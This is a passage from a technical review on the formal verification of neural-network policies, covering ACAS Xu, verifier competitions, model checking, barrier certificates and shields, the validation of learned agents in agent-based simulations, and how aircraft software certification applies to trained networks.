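The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision avoidance system that Lee and colleagues searched for failures. Its developers had calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. They didn't learn from reward, but they do the job of a policy. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advice with the lowest score is chosen.

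Each network has 300 hidden units and so up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, but Reluplex, the program Katz and colleagues wrote, had to examine only a tiny fraction of them. It searches for an input that violates the property. It lets units take values that contradict their inputs, corrects them later, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

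Reluplex proved two properties for 42 networks, each stating that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The proofs took 7.8 hours in total for one property and 3.5 hours for the other. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. For another property, Reluplex found an input for which a network's advice differed from the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

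Verifiers have become much faster since 2017, partly because of faster hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three programs, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a violation in the other 47. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of the proofs. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, and it came second in the competition overall.

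The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. It proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so a network's size is not always the main obstacle. Each of these properties concerns changes to one image, in some cases to a single pixel. The same program proved only 123 of 200 properties of two small vision transformers, a type of network related to those in language models. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the designers of this set had removed most cases with violations, so the set is a poor test of whether reported proofs are correct.

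Verifiers contain mistakes too. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times and α,β-CROWN once. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder. The organisers therefore hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

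The prey's network has 256 hidden units, slightly fewer than an ACAS Xu network. If they compute max(0, z), a current verifier could probably settle many questions about single decisions in seconds or minutes. But the prey's network may have far more inputs than an ACAS Xu network, which has five, so questions about a wide range of situations could take much longer.

### Finding all the violations

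A single counterexample may be a rare accident or one of many. Some verifiers are therefore designed to map the whole part of X in which the network chooses a forbidden action. A modeller could then collect more training data there or judge how serious the fault is. Exact maps take a lot of computation. Marzari and colleagues report a comparison in which an exact method took 6,352 seconds on a collision avoidance task. ε-ProVe, which uses sampling, found 90.5 per cent of the unsafe region in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02 per cent. For a policy that lands a spacecraft, ε-ProVe found 76.5 per cent in 12 seconds.

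Such methods give probabilistic guarantees, which hold with high confidence or for most inputs, rather than with certainty for all inputs. They can handle larger networks than exact methods can, but their guarantees are easy to misread. Suppose a verifier shows that the prey choose a forbidden action in at most 0.1 per cent of X, measured by volume. The prey may still spend much of their time in that 0.1 per cent, because their actions determine which situations they meet.

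Even a guarantee about the situations the prey actually meet weakens over a run, as the worst-case bound for Farooq and Iqbal's drones does. If the chance of a forbidden action is at most 0.1 per cent at each step, the bound on the chance of at least one forbidden action in 1,000 steps is 100 per cent.

### Following the loop

Proving that a robot never moves towards an obstacle directly ahead does not prove that it never collides. It might turn away from one wall and scrape along another. It might also satisfy the property by turning left and right for ever without going anywhere. To prove something about whole runs, the verifier needs a description of how the environment responds to each action.

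With such a description, it can follow all possible runs at once:

1. Take a set that contains every permitted starting state.
2. Calculate bounds on the actions that the network can choose in that set.
3. Use the description of the environment to calculate a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether this set includes an unsafe state. If it doesn't, return to step 2 with the new set.

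This is reachability analysis. Its difficulty is that any excess in one set carries over into the next. Suppose a robot is s metres from the centre line of a corridor, with positive values to the right, and its network moves it halfway back at every step:

π(s) = 0.5 × max(0, −s) − 0.5 × max(0, s)

s′ = s + π(s)

A robot that starts within 1 metre of the line will be within a millimetre of it after ten steps, but simple bounds on its position grow with each step. If s lies between −1 and 1, the movement lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the bounds on their sum are −1.5 and 1.5. Each further step multiplies the range by 1.5. After ten steps the bounds are about 58 metres on either side, and after 20 steps about 3,300 metres.

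The calculation ignores that the robot moves left only when it is on the right. Splitting the starting positions helps, but it takes 58 pieces to prove that the robot is within 1 metre after ten steps, and about 3,300 after 20. More advanced methods track the connection between position and movement and would solve this example exactly. But with more complicated networks and physics, some excess remains at every step. Marzari and colleagues report that the bounds of a representative method become looser as runs get longer. König and colleagues' proofs for Cart Pole also stopped short of the full run, mostly for lack of memory.

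Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for whole runs, so it is hard to say how well such methods work in general. The competition results cover only single decisions.

### Writing down what should happen over time

Properties of whole runs need a notation for time. Linear temporal logic has symbols for "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U), and combines them with ordinary logical symbols such as "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "implies" (⇒). Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot with these requirements:

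□◇office 1 ∧ □◇office 2 ∧ □(busy ⇒ ¬conference room) ∧ ◇break room

The robot must keep returning to both offices forever, stay out of the conference room whenever the room is busy, and visit the break room at least once. Without the brackets, the conference room requirement would mean that if the room is always busy, the robot is not in it now.

If a robot and its environment have a finite number of states, a verifier can prove that the robot will keep returning for ever by checking that it never enters a group of states from which it does not return. A recording cannot show this, because every recording ends.

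For the prey, a modeller might write

□(seen ⇒ ◇hidden)

A temporal logic formula can require that whenever the predator sees a prey agent, the prey agent eventually gets behind a barrier. But this also allows the prey agent to wander in the open for an hour first. Signal temporal logic, which extends temporal logic to measured quantities, adds time limits, so ◇[0, 2] hidden means "hidden at some point within the next two seconds". It can also measure how narrowly a run satisfies or violates the property. A formula like this would specify part of the intended behaviour, although the modeller would still have to choose the time limit.

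### Model checking

When chance affects the outcome, the useful result is often the probability that a property holds. Probabilistic model checking can calculate this if the environment has a finite number of states and the modeller knows how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, only chance determines what happens next, so the environment and policy together form a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each possible move between them.

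*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that builds this chain for a trained network and passes it to a model checker called Storm. COOL-MC begins in the starting state, runs the network to get an action, and adds all the states that could follow, with their probabilities. It repeats this for every new state until none are left. The chain leaves out states that the policy never reaches, which saves a lot of memory.

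Storm then calculates the probability p(s) of reaching the goal from each state s:

p(s) = sum over s′ of P(s′|s, π(s)) × p(s′)

The value is 1 at the goal and 0 in states from which the goal is out of reach. Suppose the robot's next action takes it to the goal with probability 0.6, leaves it where it is with probability 0.3 and causes a collision with probability 0.1. Then p = 0.6 + 0.3p, so p is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. This covers runs of every length, so apart from a small numerical error, the result does not get worse with time as the bounds for the corridor robot did. A requirement to reach the goal without a collision with a probability of at least 0.99 has the form

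P≥0.99(¬collision U goal)

and this robot fails it.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to medical decisions. It also removes an input from the policy and recalculates the patient's probability of survival. Unlike an importance map, the change in this probability shows how much the input matters over the whole course of treatment.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) examines small policy networks whose weights were written directly by language models, without any training. The model checker works the same way wherever the weights come from. In one task, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid had to complete two passenger trips, stopping for fuel on the way. All six networks did so with probability 1. Gross then checked the same networks on three trips. Four completed them with probability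 1 and two with probability 0. The original proof was correct, but it didn't cover decisions after the second trip because the property was already satisfied by then.

Another requirement was that, until it has completed both trips, the taxi must never carry a passenger while it has less than 4 units of fuel. One network satisfied this with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of the states. After the language model corrected many of the wrong choices, the network chose optimally in 98.4 per cent of the states, but its probability of satisfying the requirement fell to 0. One bad decision is enough to violate the requirement if every run passes through that state, while thousands of bad decisions in states the taxi never reaches have no effect. A further round of corrections, this time using the model checker's result, repaired the network.

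Model checking can also show that no policy can meet a requirement. On a slippery grid with holes, the model checker Storm calculated that the best possible policy reaches the goal with probability 0.822. If the requirement is 0.9, no amount of training will help, and either the requirement or the environment has to change.

### The size of the model

The largest model in Gross's experiments had 16,496 states. An agent-based model has far more. Suppose a modeller divides the surface in the predator-prey model into 100 × 100 cells and includes one predator and ten prey. Their positions allow 10,000¹¹, or 10⁴⁴, combinations, before counting the directions they face or the points on the surface. Starting from random positions, the agents could reach a large share of these combinations, so leaving out unreachable states would not reduce the number much.

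The modeller would also have to describe the environment in a language the model checker accepts. The predator-prey model runs in a game engine on a continuous surface, so the modeller would have to write a simplified second version. Any proof would apply to that version, and someone would have to show that the two versions match closely enough. Farooq and Iqbal examined two drones at a time, an approximation that made their drone problem manageable.

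A verifier can check each agent in a group separately, but Marzari and colleagues consider it an open question when this guarantees anything about the group as a whole. Two robots that are each certain to stop for an obstacle may still block each other in a doorway forever. Networks with memory are also difficult to verify, because the verifier has to determine which memory states the agent could actually have. Olmez and colleagues switched off their prey's memory, so this problem does not arise in their work.

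### Certificates and shields

A safety certificate avoids following a run step by step. One common type is a barrier function B, which gives every state a number and satisfies three conditions:

- B(s) is at least 0 in every permitted starting state.
- B(s) is below 0 in every unsafe state.
- Whenever B(s) is at least 0, the policy's action leads to a state in which B is again at least 0.

If all three hold, the agent can never reach an unsafe state. For the corridor robot, suppose being more than 1 metre from the centre line is unsafe, and let B(s) = 1 − |s|. The verifier then only has to show that a robot within 1 metre of the line is still within 1 metre after one step. The same simple bounds prove this with two pieces, one for each side of the line. This proof covers any number of steps, whereas following the robot for 20 steps took about 3,300 pieces.

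Finding a suitable function, however, is much harder for most policies than for the corridor robot. Researchers often train a second network as the certificate, and then they have to verify that network too. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, which covered all states within set limits for systems with two to six variables. Three programs settled all 12, proving six and finding violations in the other six. In another set, two programs settled all 80 problems about the stability of a flying robot, with 68 proofs. Those problems used a small network in place of the robot's physics, so the proofs hold for the real robot only as far as this network describes it correctly.

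A shield corrects the policy while it is running. It checks each action the policy proposes against a rule or certificate and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. For the obstacle example, the shield could be a single line: if an obstacle is directly ahead and the proposed action is to move forward, turn instead. This restores a rule that people can read and that applies whatever the network has learned. More demanding shields have to look ahead, since a fast vehicle must brake long before the obstacle is close. Marzari and colleagues report that shields can guarantee safety during a run, but that researchers have demonstrated them mainly in small environments with a limited number of states.

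A shield suits a robot better than it suits a scientific model. If a modeller adds a shield that sends the prey behind a barrier whenever the predator appears, the prey will certainly hide. But they will hide because the modeller wrote that rule, so the simulation can no longer show whether prey learn to hide.

### The limits of a proof

A verifier checks a policy only against the property as written. In the obstacle example, Marzari and colleagues define Y as the set of unsafe outputs but then write it as max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which describes the safe ones. A verifier using this formula would report a violation if the robot turned away from the obstacle, and would approve a robot that always drove straight into it. Readers of the survey can easily tell what the formula should be, but a verifier cannot.

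A correctly written property can also be the wrong one to check. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. These later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, which may have been to turn. Reluplex had correctly found the violations, but deciding that they did not matter required people who knew what the system was for.

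Every proof also depends on assumptions about the environment. The ACAS Xu proofs concern the advice that the networks give, and Katz and colleagues did not prove that following this advice prevents collisions, which they left to future work. A proof that the prey escape from a predator with two fixed rules would not cover a predator that patrols the edge. Proofs therefore verify a policy but do not validate it, because people still have to judge whether the specification and the assumptions are right.

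Supporters of formal methods can reply that complete validation is often unnecessary. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, may need only a few well-chosen properties. An aviation authority might want proof that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead, but not need to know why it prefers left turns to right turns. This reply is strong where people know the dangers in advance and can describe them in terms of what the system measures. Verifying only a few properties is also much easier, because they may concern only a small part of what the network does.

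The reply is weaker for the prey, because a list of forbidden actions does not describe what they have learned. A prey agent that stands still for the whole run obeys a rule against moving forward with an obstacle directly ahead, but it does not forage, evade or hide. The modeller could add a property for each of these behaviours, but would then have to specify most of what the agent was supposed to learn.

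## Validating learned agents in simulation models

In many simulation models, each agent represents a person, a firm or an animal, and modellers want it to behave like the original. A drone controller, by contrast, should do its job as well as possible. People forget things, copy their neighbours and settle for results that are good enough, so an agent that has learned the best possible policy may represent them poorly. Modellers check the resemblance by comparing learned agents with hand-written ones, with theory and with observations.

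### The purpose of the model

How closely agents must resemble what they represent depends on the model's purpose. In 2019, Bruce Edmonds and colleagues distinguished seven purposes of simulation models. *Using Machine Learning for Agent Specifications in Agent-Based Models and Simulations* (2023) reviews 71 articles in which modellers used machine learning to build their agents, and sorts the models by these purposes.

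A model meant for prediction has to reliably predict data that the modeller does not yet have. The reasons behind the agents' choices matter less as long as the forecasts stay accurate. A model meant for explanation has to provide a possible chain of causes from an event to its consequences, so the explanation fails if the agents produce the right outcome for reasons that no real person could have. An illustration only has to communicate an idea clearly and is not meant as a claim about the world. The predator-prey model was an illustration, so nobody needs to compare its prey with real fish, but readers do need to understand what the prey are doing.

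The other purposes are description, analogy, building a shared understanding within a group, and theoretical exposition, which means working out the consequences of a mechanism. Theoretical exposition requires a nearly complete understanding of how the simulation behaves, which is hard to achieve when a network makes the decisions.

Most of the 71 articles do not state their purpose clearly, so two researchers had to infer it independently from each article and then settle their disagreements. An unclear purpose is a problem for validation because a reader who doesn't know what a model is for cannot tell what its tests should have shown.

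### A learned agent and its rule-based twin

Klügl and Nordås (2023), in *Modelling Agent Decision Making in Agent-based Simulation*, built the same model of technology uptake twice, once with hand-written decision rules and once with learned decisions. Each of its 200 manufacturers either hires engineering consultants or licenses software that automates the consultants' work, and each of its 60 engineering firms supplies one or the other. Switching to software becomes cheaper as more manufacturers use it. All firms start with consultancy.

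In the hand-written version, a manufacturer picks the option with the higher expected profit. An engineering firm does the same, but it cannot know how much software it will sell, so it draws its future market share at random, up to a fixed limit.

In the learned version, each firm keeps only two numbers, its estimates of the profit from consultancy and from software. At the end of a round it updates the number for the option a that it chose:

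Qₜ(a) = (1 − α) Qₜ₋₁(a) + α rₜ

Here rₜ is the profit in that round and α is 0.5, so the new estimate is halfway between the old one and the latest profit. The rule has no state and no term for future rewards. The firm chooses at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the option with the higher estimated value. ε starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 1 per cent each round, to about 0.33 after 100 rounds, but never falls below a small minimum.

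Klügl and Nordås averaged the results over 30 runs:

| | Written decisions | Learned decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the model settles | About 50 cycles | About 1,000 episodes |
| Manufacturers using software | S-shaped rise to 100% | Random start, drop, then S-shaped rise to almost 100% |
| Engineering firms selling software | Zigzag rise to almost 100% | Rise to almost 100% without the zigzag |

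The zigzag occurs because engineering firms overestimate their share of the market, switch to software, lose money and switch back. Learning firms form no expectations, so they cannot overestimate their share.

The learning firms are slow because they have to try an option to find out whether it is profitable. A manufacturer that chooses software but cannot recruit the engineers to run it produces nothing and still has costs, so it records a loss. Suppose such losses have lowered its estimated value for software to −8, while its estimate for consultancy is 2, and that software would now earn 4 per round. The next three tries raise the estimate for software to −2, then 1, then 2.5, and the firm starts to prefer software only after the third. Until then, it tries software only when it chooses at random. When Klügl and Nordås let ε, the probability of a random choice, approach zero, the firms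 settled too early.

Both versions end in almost full adoption. Klügl and Nordås call their example "rather benign" because one outcome strongly attracts the whole model. The software becomes cheaper with every new user, so almost any firm that follows profit will probably end up with it. The comparison therefore supports their conclusion that the result does not depend on how the firms decide, but it cannot show whether real firms decide by forecasting or by trial and error.

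The different paths matter more if the model is meant for prediction. A cycle in the written version can represent the interval at which companies normally make such decisions, but an episode in the learned version cannot represent a year, because no real company buys software at random to see what happens. Klügl and Nordås therefore say that the learned version cannot be used to predict how long adoption will take, only whether it is faster under one setting than another. In both versions, for example, adoption was faster when the manufacturers' product sold at a lower price. The effect of model size differed between the versions, since learning worked only in models with enough agents.

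If a learned agent disagrees with its written twin, the fault may lie in the twin. The written model's results depended heavily on the limit for the guessed market share. With some values, the engineering firms were far too optimistic, and with others they were too cautious ever to switch. The learning settings, apart from the minimum for ε, changed only the speed. In an earlier version of the written model, manufacturers minimised cost. Klügl and Nordås changed this to maximising profit, which is easier to match with a reward, and adoption slowed although economic theory predicts no difference. They also describe the manufacturers' switch as irreversible in one place but say in another that manufacturers can return to consultancy.

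A learning firm's policy is easy to read because it consists of two numbers. But Klügl and Nordås point out that the modeller also has to explain why the firm learned those numbers, which is harder because each firm has its own history of random trials.

### Other comparisons with rules

Brearcliffe and Crooks (2020), in *Creating Intelligent Agents*, made a similar comparison in Sugarscape, a model whose agents gather sugar on a grid. The original agents follow Rule M and move to the nearest free place with the most sugar. Brearcliffe and Crooks had two groups compete and let them fight. Each group used Rule M, Q-learning, SARSA (a close relative of Q-learning), or an evolutionary method in which new agents inherit traits from the richest members of their group. They ran every pairing 50 times for about 20,000 steps.

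Groups that followed Rule M always gathered more sugar than groups that learned. This does not show that learning is unsuitable for Sugarscape, because Brearcliffe and Crooks did not tune the learning settings. Their Q-learning and SARSA agents also always chose at random in at least 5 per cent of cases. Agents that never met an enemy had no chance to learn when to attack or retreat.

The design includes a check for bias, because two groups using the same method on a fair map should do equally well. When Brearcliffe and Crooks switched which group used which method during testing, they noticed that the original model's lopsided sugar map affected some results, so they replaced it with a symmetrical one. On the new map, groups using the same method did equally well, except when both used the evolutionary method, in which case the blue group always did as well as the red group or slightly better.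 They ruled out coding errors and the order in which the agents act, but did not find the cause. Without comparing groups that used the same method, they might have mistaken this bias for an effect of learning.

Rule M is only one of many rules its designers could have chosen, so whether a learned agent beats it is weak evidence of the agent's quality. Networks of queues provide a better standard because people already know good rules for them. Learning agents in a simulation of such networks found efficient policies during the run. This is good evidence that the training works, but not that the agents behave like real queue managers, who may not follow efficient policies.

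A modeller can also use a learning algorithm to derive rules for the agents, then run the simulation without it. *Machine Learning to Derive Complex Behaviour in Agent-Based Modellzing* (Augustijn, Abdulkareem and colleagues, 2020) describes a cholera model in which a learning algorithm originally controlled the agents. The researchers then applied a learning algorithm directly to behavioural data and wrote the results into the model as rules. They judged this a good alternative when the agents are supposed to reflect data, and noted that learning inside the agents can make their rules less transparent. The method needs a large dataset covering every type of agent over the whole period. It also assumes that people will keep behaving as they did in the data, which may be wrong if the model is meant to test a new policy.

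### A game with a known best answer

Theory sometimes tells the modeller what the best policy is. Osoba, Vardavas and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Focused Agent-Based Modeling Using RL Behavioral Models*, used the minority game, in which 301 players each choose 0 or 1 and those in the smaller group win. The default players remember the last two winning choices. Each of them holds two random strategies for responding to this memory and uses the one that would have won more often so far. A population of such players produces a repeating series of winners, such as

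1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0

A player who remembers only two results cannot always predict the next one, because 1, 1 is followed by 1 in one part of the cycle and by 0 in another. Three results are enough, since every combination of three occurs exactly once in the cycle. Osoba and colleagues trained a network against 300 default players and gave it the last three results as input. In each of ten trials with different populations, the network learned to win every round against the population it had trained against.

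Osoba and colleagues then tested a trained network against 100 new populations, and it no longer always won. These populations also produced repeating series, but sometimes with the labels of the two choices swapped. The cycle above then becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. A network that has learned the right response to each combination in the original cycle is right in only four of the eight positions, no better than chance. If they had tested the network only against its training population, they would have recorded a perfect score.

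Training against a new population each time did not solve the problem when the network saw only three results. Even five results are not enough, because the sequence 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 occurs in both cycles but is followed by 0 in the original and 1 in the other. Osoba and colleagues state that perfect play against all populations requires a memory of six results.

When only one agent learns in the minority game, the modeller knows the best possible result, can measure how far the agent falls short, and can work out why. Few models of people have a known best result. Even the minority game has none once several agents learn, because each agent's best choice then depends on what the others have learned. When Osoba and colleagues let three of ten players learn, the three improved, but comparisons with the default players gave no clear result.

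### Better results than real people

Osoba and colleagues also trained agents in a model of influenza. It simulates about ten thousand people who represent the population of Portland, Oregon, and who decide each year whether to get vaccinated. In the full model, the probability that a person does so is

w = βₐv + β_b φ + β_c ψ

where v reflects past experience with flu and vaccination, φ the advice of health workers, and ψ fixed factors such as cost. The weights β add up to 1. The modellers used surveys of Americans to estimate how such experiences change people's behaviour. For the experiments they kept only the term for experience.

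The learning agent received a reward for each season without flu. In a comparison over 100 seasons after training, its share of flu-free seasons was a couple of percentage points higher than that of an agent with the default behaviour. If an agent avoids flu in about 90 per cent of seasons, chance alone can easily move that share by 3 percentage points, so the improvement may not be real.

Learning the optimal policy would be a success for an agent that advises patients, but it may be a fault in an agent that represents a patient. If the reward in a vaccination model leaves out cost, inconvenience and fear of needles, and the vaccine gives any protection, the best policy is to get vaccinated every year. Many real people skip the vaccine, so a health authority that used such agents to plan a campaign would probably expect too many people to turn up.

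Osoba and colleagues could answer that the reward was incomplete. They argue that learned agents can represent people if the modeller knows what people value and can express it as a reward. They also see an advantage in the fact that the method does not specify how people reach their decisions, because data often cannot identify this and because they think analysts often care more about what people do than about the thinking behind it. Leaving the decision process unspecified is reasonable while conditions stay the same, but it is risky when the model is used to predict the effects of a new policy, because two ways of deciding that produce the same behaviour today may respond differently to the change.

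### Several policies, one pattern

Modellers use the term equifinality when different mechanisms lead to the same overall result. Consider two invented models of vaccination:

- Model A: every person gets vaccinated with a probability of 50 per cent each year, whatever they did before.
- Model B: half of the people get vaccinated every year and the other half never do.

Suppose that in model A everyone has a 50 per cent chance of getting vaccinated each year, while in model B half the population always gets vaccinated and the other half never does. Both predict about 50 per cent coverage each year, so records showing that figure support them equally. Suppose the authorities then send a reminder to everyone who got vaccinated last year, and that it raises the probability to 80 per cent for anyone who was undecided. In model A, coverage rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 65 per cent, in the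 first year. In model B nothing changes, because the reminder goes only to people who would have got vaccinated anyway. A model that matches the records can therefore wrongly predict a policy's effect.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, describe this as a general limit of agent-based models, which can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern but not that it is necessary. The limit applies as much to written rules as to learned policies, but with written rules a modeller can compare the two mechanisms and see where their results would differ. In the example, a modeller could see from the rules that it would be useful to check the share of vaccinated people who get vaccinated two years in a row, which is about 50 per cent in model A and 100 per cent in model B.

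If two trained networks both produced 50 per cent coverage, the modeller would first have to find out whether they worked differently. Methods for explaining a policy or turning it into rules can help, but only as far as their results accurately represent the network. Learning also adds rival mechanisms, because several policies may earn the same reward. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* mentions multiple optimal policies as one reason why learned agent-based models are hard to compare. A modeller who writes rules chooses one mechanism and can defend that choice, whereas the random seed may determine which mechanism a model learns.

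Ecologists reduce the problem through pattern-oriented modelling, which compares a model with several patterns at once, at the level of individuals as well as the whole population. If one in five wrong mechanisms would match any given pattern by accident, and the patterns are independent, only one in 125 would match all three of a set of three patterns. Adding patterns that all follow from the same cause rules out far fewer wrong mechanisms.

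The simulation by Klügl and Nordås shows how a second pattern can help distinguish two versions of a model. Both versions produce the S-shaped curve that researchers have found in many studies of new technology, so matching that curve does not show which version is more realistic. The zigzag among the engineering firms could show this if anyone had records of real firms switching to software and back. Klügl and Nordås describe their model as a theoretical abstraction, not a case study for which they could collect such data.

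Another suggestion is to train agents to reproduce data on adoption rather than to maximise profit. This would bring the agents' behaviour closer to what has been observed, but a match with the same data would then only show that the training had worked. The modeller would have to keep some data back for validation, preferably from a period or place with different conditions.

Modellers who use language models as agents face a similar criticism. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 such studies and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking people, or another language model, whether the behaviour seemed believable. Even studies that used real data often compared the wrong thing. For example, a model of how a recommendation algorithm affects social media users might show that simulated posts resemble real ones in style, although the result depends on when and how users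 react to each other.

### Metrics for an epidemic model

*Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* proposes measures that combine reward with knowledge of the subject. The learner in its case study is a policymaker who sets lockdowns and vaccination drives once a week for 1,000 simulated people over 100 days. The researchers ranked eight versions of two learning algorithms on five measures:

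- the average reward during training
- the median reward in test runs
- the share of possible situations that the learner visited in training
- the share of situations and of situation-action pairs together that it visited
- the share of test runs with a sequence of actions leading to the best situation, in which less than 5 per cent of people are mildly ill, less than 5 per cent are in hospital and less than 5 per cent of households are short of supplies

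The last measure draws on knowledge of epidemics. It is easy to interpret, but the overall ranking can hide a poor result on it. When good masks were plentiful, the algorithm TD3 ranked first although it reached the best situation in only 35 per cent of its test runs. Two other versions reached it in all of theirs, and one of them also had the highest reward. Greater exploration during training raised TD3's ranking. Exploration may make a policy more reliable, but a health minister would presumably care more about how the epidemic ends.

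The ranking also changed with the conditions. When good masks were scarce, TD3 fell to sixth place, and the version that had been sixth came first. The measures can help someone choose an algorithm for one scenario, but that algorithm may not be the best choice for another.

All five measures concern performance or exploration, which suits a learner meant to find a good policy for a government to consider. None of them compares the learner's decisions with those of a real government, so they would not suit a learner meant to represent how governments behave. The ranking also does not test whether the simulated residents' decisions, about masks and shopping for example, resemble what people do.

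### Transparency in published models

*Using Machine Learning for Agent Specifications in Agent-Based Models and Simulations* counts 38 applications of reinforcement learning, far more than of any other technique, including neural networks (12) and decision trees (10). Modellers hoped to make the agents' behaviour more accurate in 65 applications, and to make the model easier to understand in only six. The reviewers suspect that opaque techniques discourage people from using machine learning in illustrations and in models that a group builds together.

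They recommend decision trees or Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probability of one thing depends on others) for explanation, illustration and theoretical exposition, and reinforcement learning only for prediction. They are sceptical of adding a second model to explain an opaque one, because such explanations are often unreliable. Cummings and Crooks added such a model in 2020, using a readable diagram of states to predict what their learning agents would do.

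The advice to match the technique to the purpose is sensible, but the evidence for using reinforcement learning in predictions is thin. The reviewers recorded how often and why modellers used it to improve accuracy, but did not measure whether the resulting forecasts were right. The categories also overlap, since modellers can train a decision tree by reinforcement learning.

### What modellers record

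Since each modeller chooses a different comparison, readers need to know exactly what was in the model and what the modeller checked. The most widely used standard for describing agent-based models is ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details). An extension, ODD+D, adds questions about human decisions, including learning. A separate protocol, TRACE, covers how modellers tested and evaluated a model.

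*VISA*, published in July 2026, replaces most of the prose with eight linked tables. These describe a learned agent in the same way as any other agent, and they also include its training configuration. A program can then use nineteen rules to check whether the tables are consistent with one another. One rule allows an agent to base its decisions only on its own variables and those the tables allow it to observe. Checking this could expose a fault in a learned agent, such as prey that receive the position of a predator hidden behind a barrier.

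But the rules check only whether the description is complete and consistent. An agent with an untrained network could pass all nineteen. Behaviour is covered in the validation table, where the modeller states which quantity to check, against which data and by which measure. Other people can add their own tests. For the prey, the modeller might enter the share of encounters in which a prey agent gets behind a barrier within two seconds. The protocol makes it obvious if nobody has entered such a test, but it doesn't specify which tests a learned agent needs.

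Zhou He, who proposed the protocol, tried it on three existing models and reproduced two of them in another programming language. In one, wolves pass their stride length on to their offspring. Their average stride shrank from 1.0 to 0.78 when longer strides used more energy and grew to 1.18 when they did not, and the new program showed the same reversal. This is good evidence that the tables can record the content of a rule-based model. None of the three models contains a trained policy, so the claim that the protocol also works for learned agents has yet to be tested.

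Later studies of learned agents have not settled on a common procedure either. In *The Emergence of Complex Behaviours in Agent-Based Models using Reinforcement Learning*, Olmez (2023) extended the work on predators and prey to burglary and housing markets, and judged the agents by whether their behaviour agreed with the established literature in each field. Klügl and Nordås (2023) used a hand-written counterpart, and the epidemic researchers designed their own measures. A framework published by He and colleagues in 2026 is meant to standardise validation for agent-based models in general. Other groups may share a procedure for learned agents, but the methods in these few studies differ too much for a reader to compare their results.

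## What certification procedures ask of learned behaviour

Unlike modellers, companies that write aircraft software cannot each choose how to check it. An aviation authority has to approve the software, and it judges the evidence against industry-wide standards. These standards are a good example of a systematic procedure, but they were designed for hand-written programs.

### Following one rule

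The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. It requires traceability, which means developers must be able to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and each piece of code to the requirement it serves. The amount of evidence required depends on how much harm a failure could do, rated from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety).

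Take an invented warning about landing gear:

1. The system requirement is that the aircraft warns the pilots if they are about to land with the wheels up.
2. The software requirement is more exact: sound the warning whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down.
3. A programmer writes the line "if altitude < 500 and not gear_locked, sound the warning".
4. A tester checks that the warning sounds at 499 feet with the gear unlocked. It must stay silent at 500 feet with the gear unlocked, and at 499 feet with the gear locked.

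Reviewers can follow the chain forwards to find unfinished work, such as a requirement without a test, and backwards to find behaviour that nobody asked for. Suppose a reviewer finds another line that silences the warning when the flaps are fully extended, and no requirement mentions flaps. The developers must then delete the line or write the missing requirement, which safety engineers will assess. The reviewer can find this fault even if nobody thought to run a test with the flaps extended.

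The 500-foot threshold appears in a requirement, where a pilot can read it and object, although traceability does not show that the threshold is sensible.

### Where the chain breaks

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that trained networks do not fit certification standards, because the standards assume that people specify a system's behaviour explicitly, while a network's behaviour comes from correlations it has learned.

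Suppose an authority had to approve the prey's network, and the modeller wrote a requirement that a prey agent must get behind a barrier within two seconds of the predator seeing it. The modeller could still test this requirement, but could trace it in the code only to the network's weights as a whole, since any of them may contribute to hiding.

The backward check fails completely, because a reviewer cannot usefully trace a single weight to the requirement it serves. No single line of code contains the habit of avoiding the centre either, so a reviewer cannot come across it as they would the line about flaps. Coverage measures do not solve this problem, because one test case can be enough for 100 per cent coverage of a network.

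Bezzecchi and colleagues also note that developers train a network on powerful computers, but the aircraft runs it on small embedded ones with different software. If two actions have scores of 0.5001 and 0.5000, a slight difference in rounding can change which one the network chooses.

### Learning assurance

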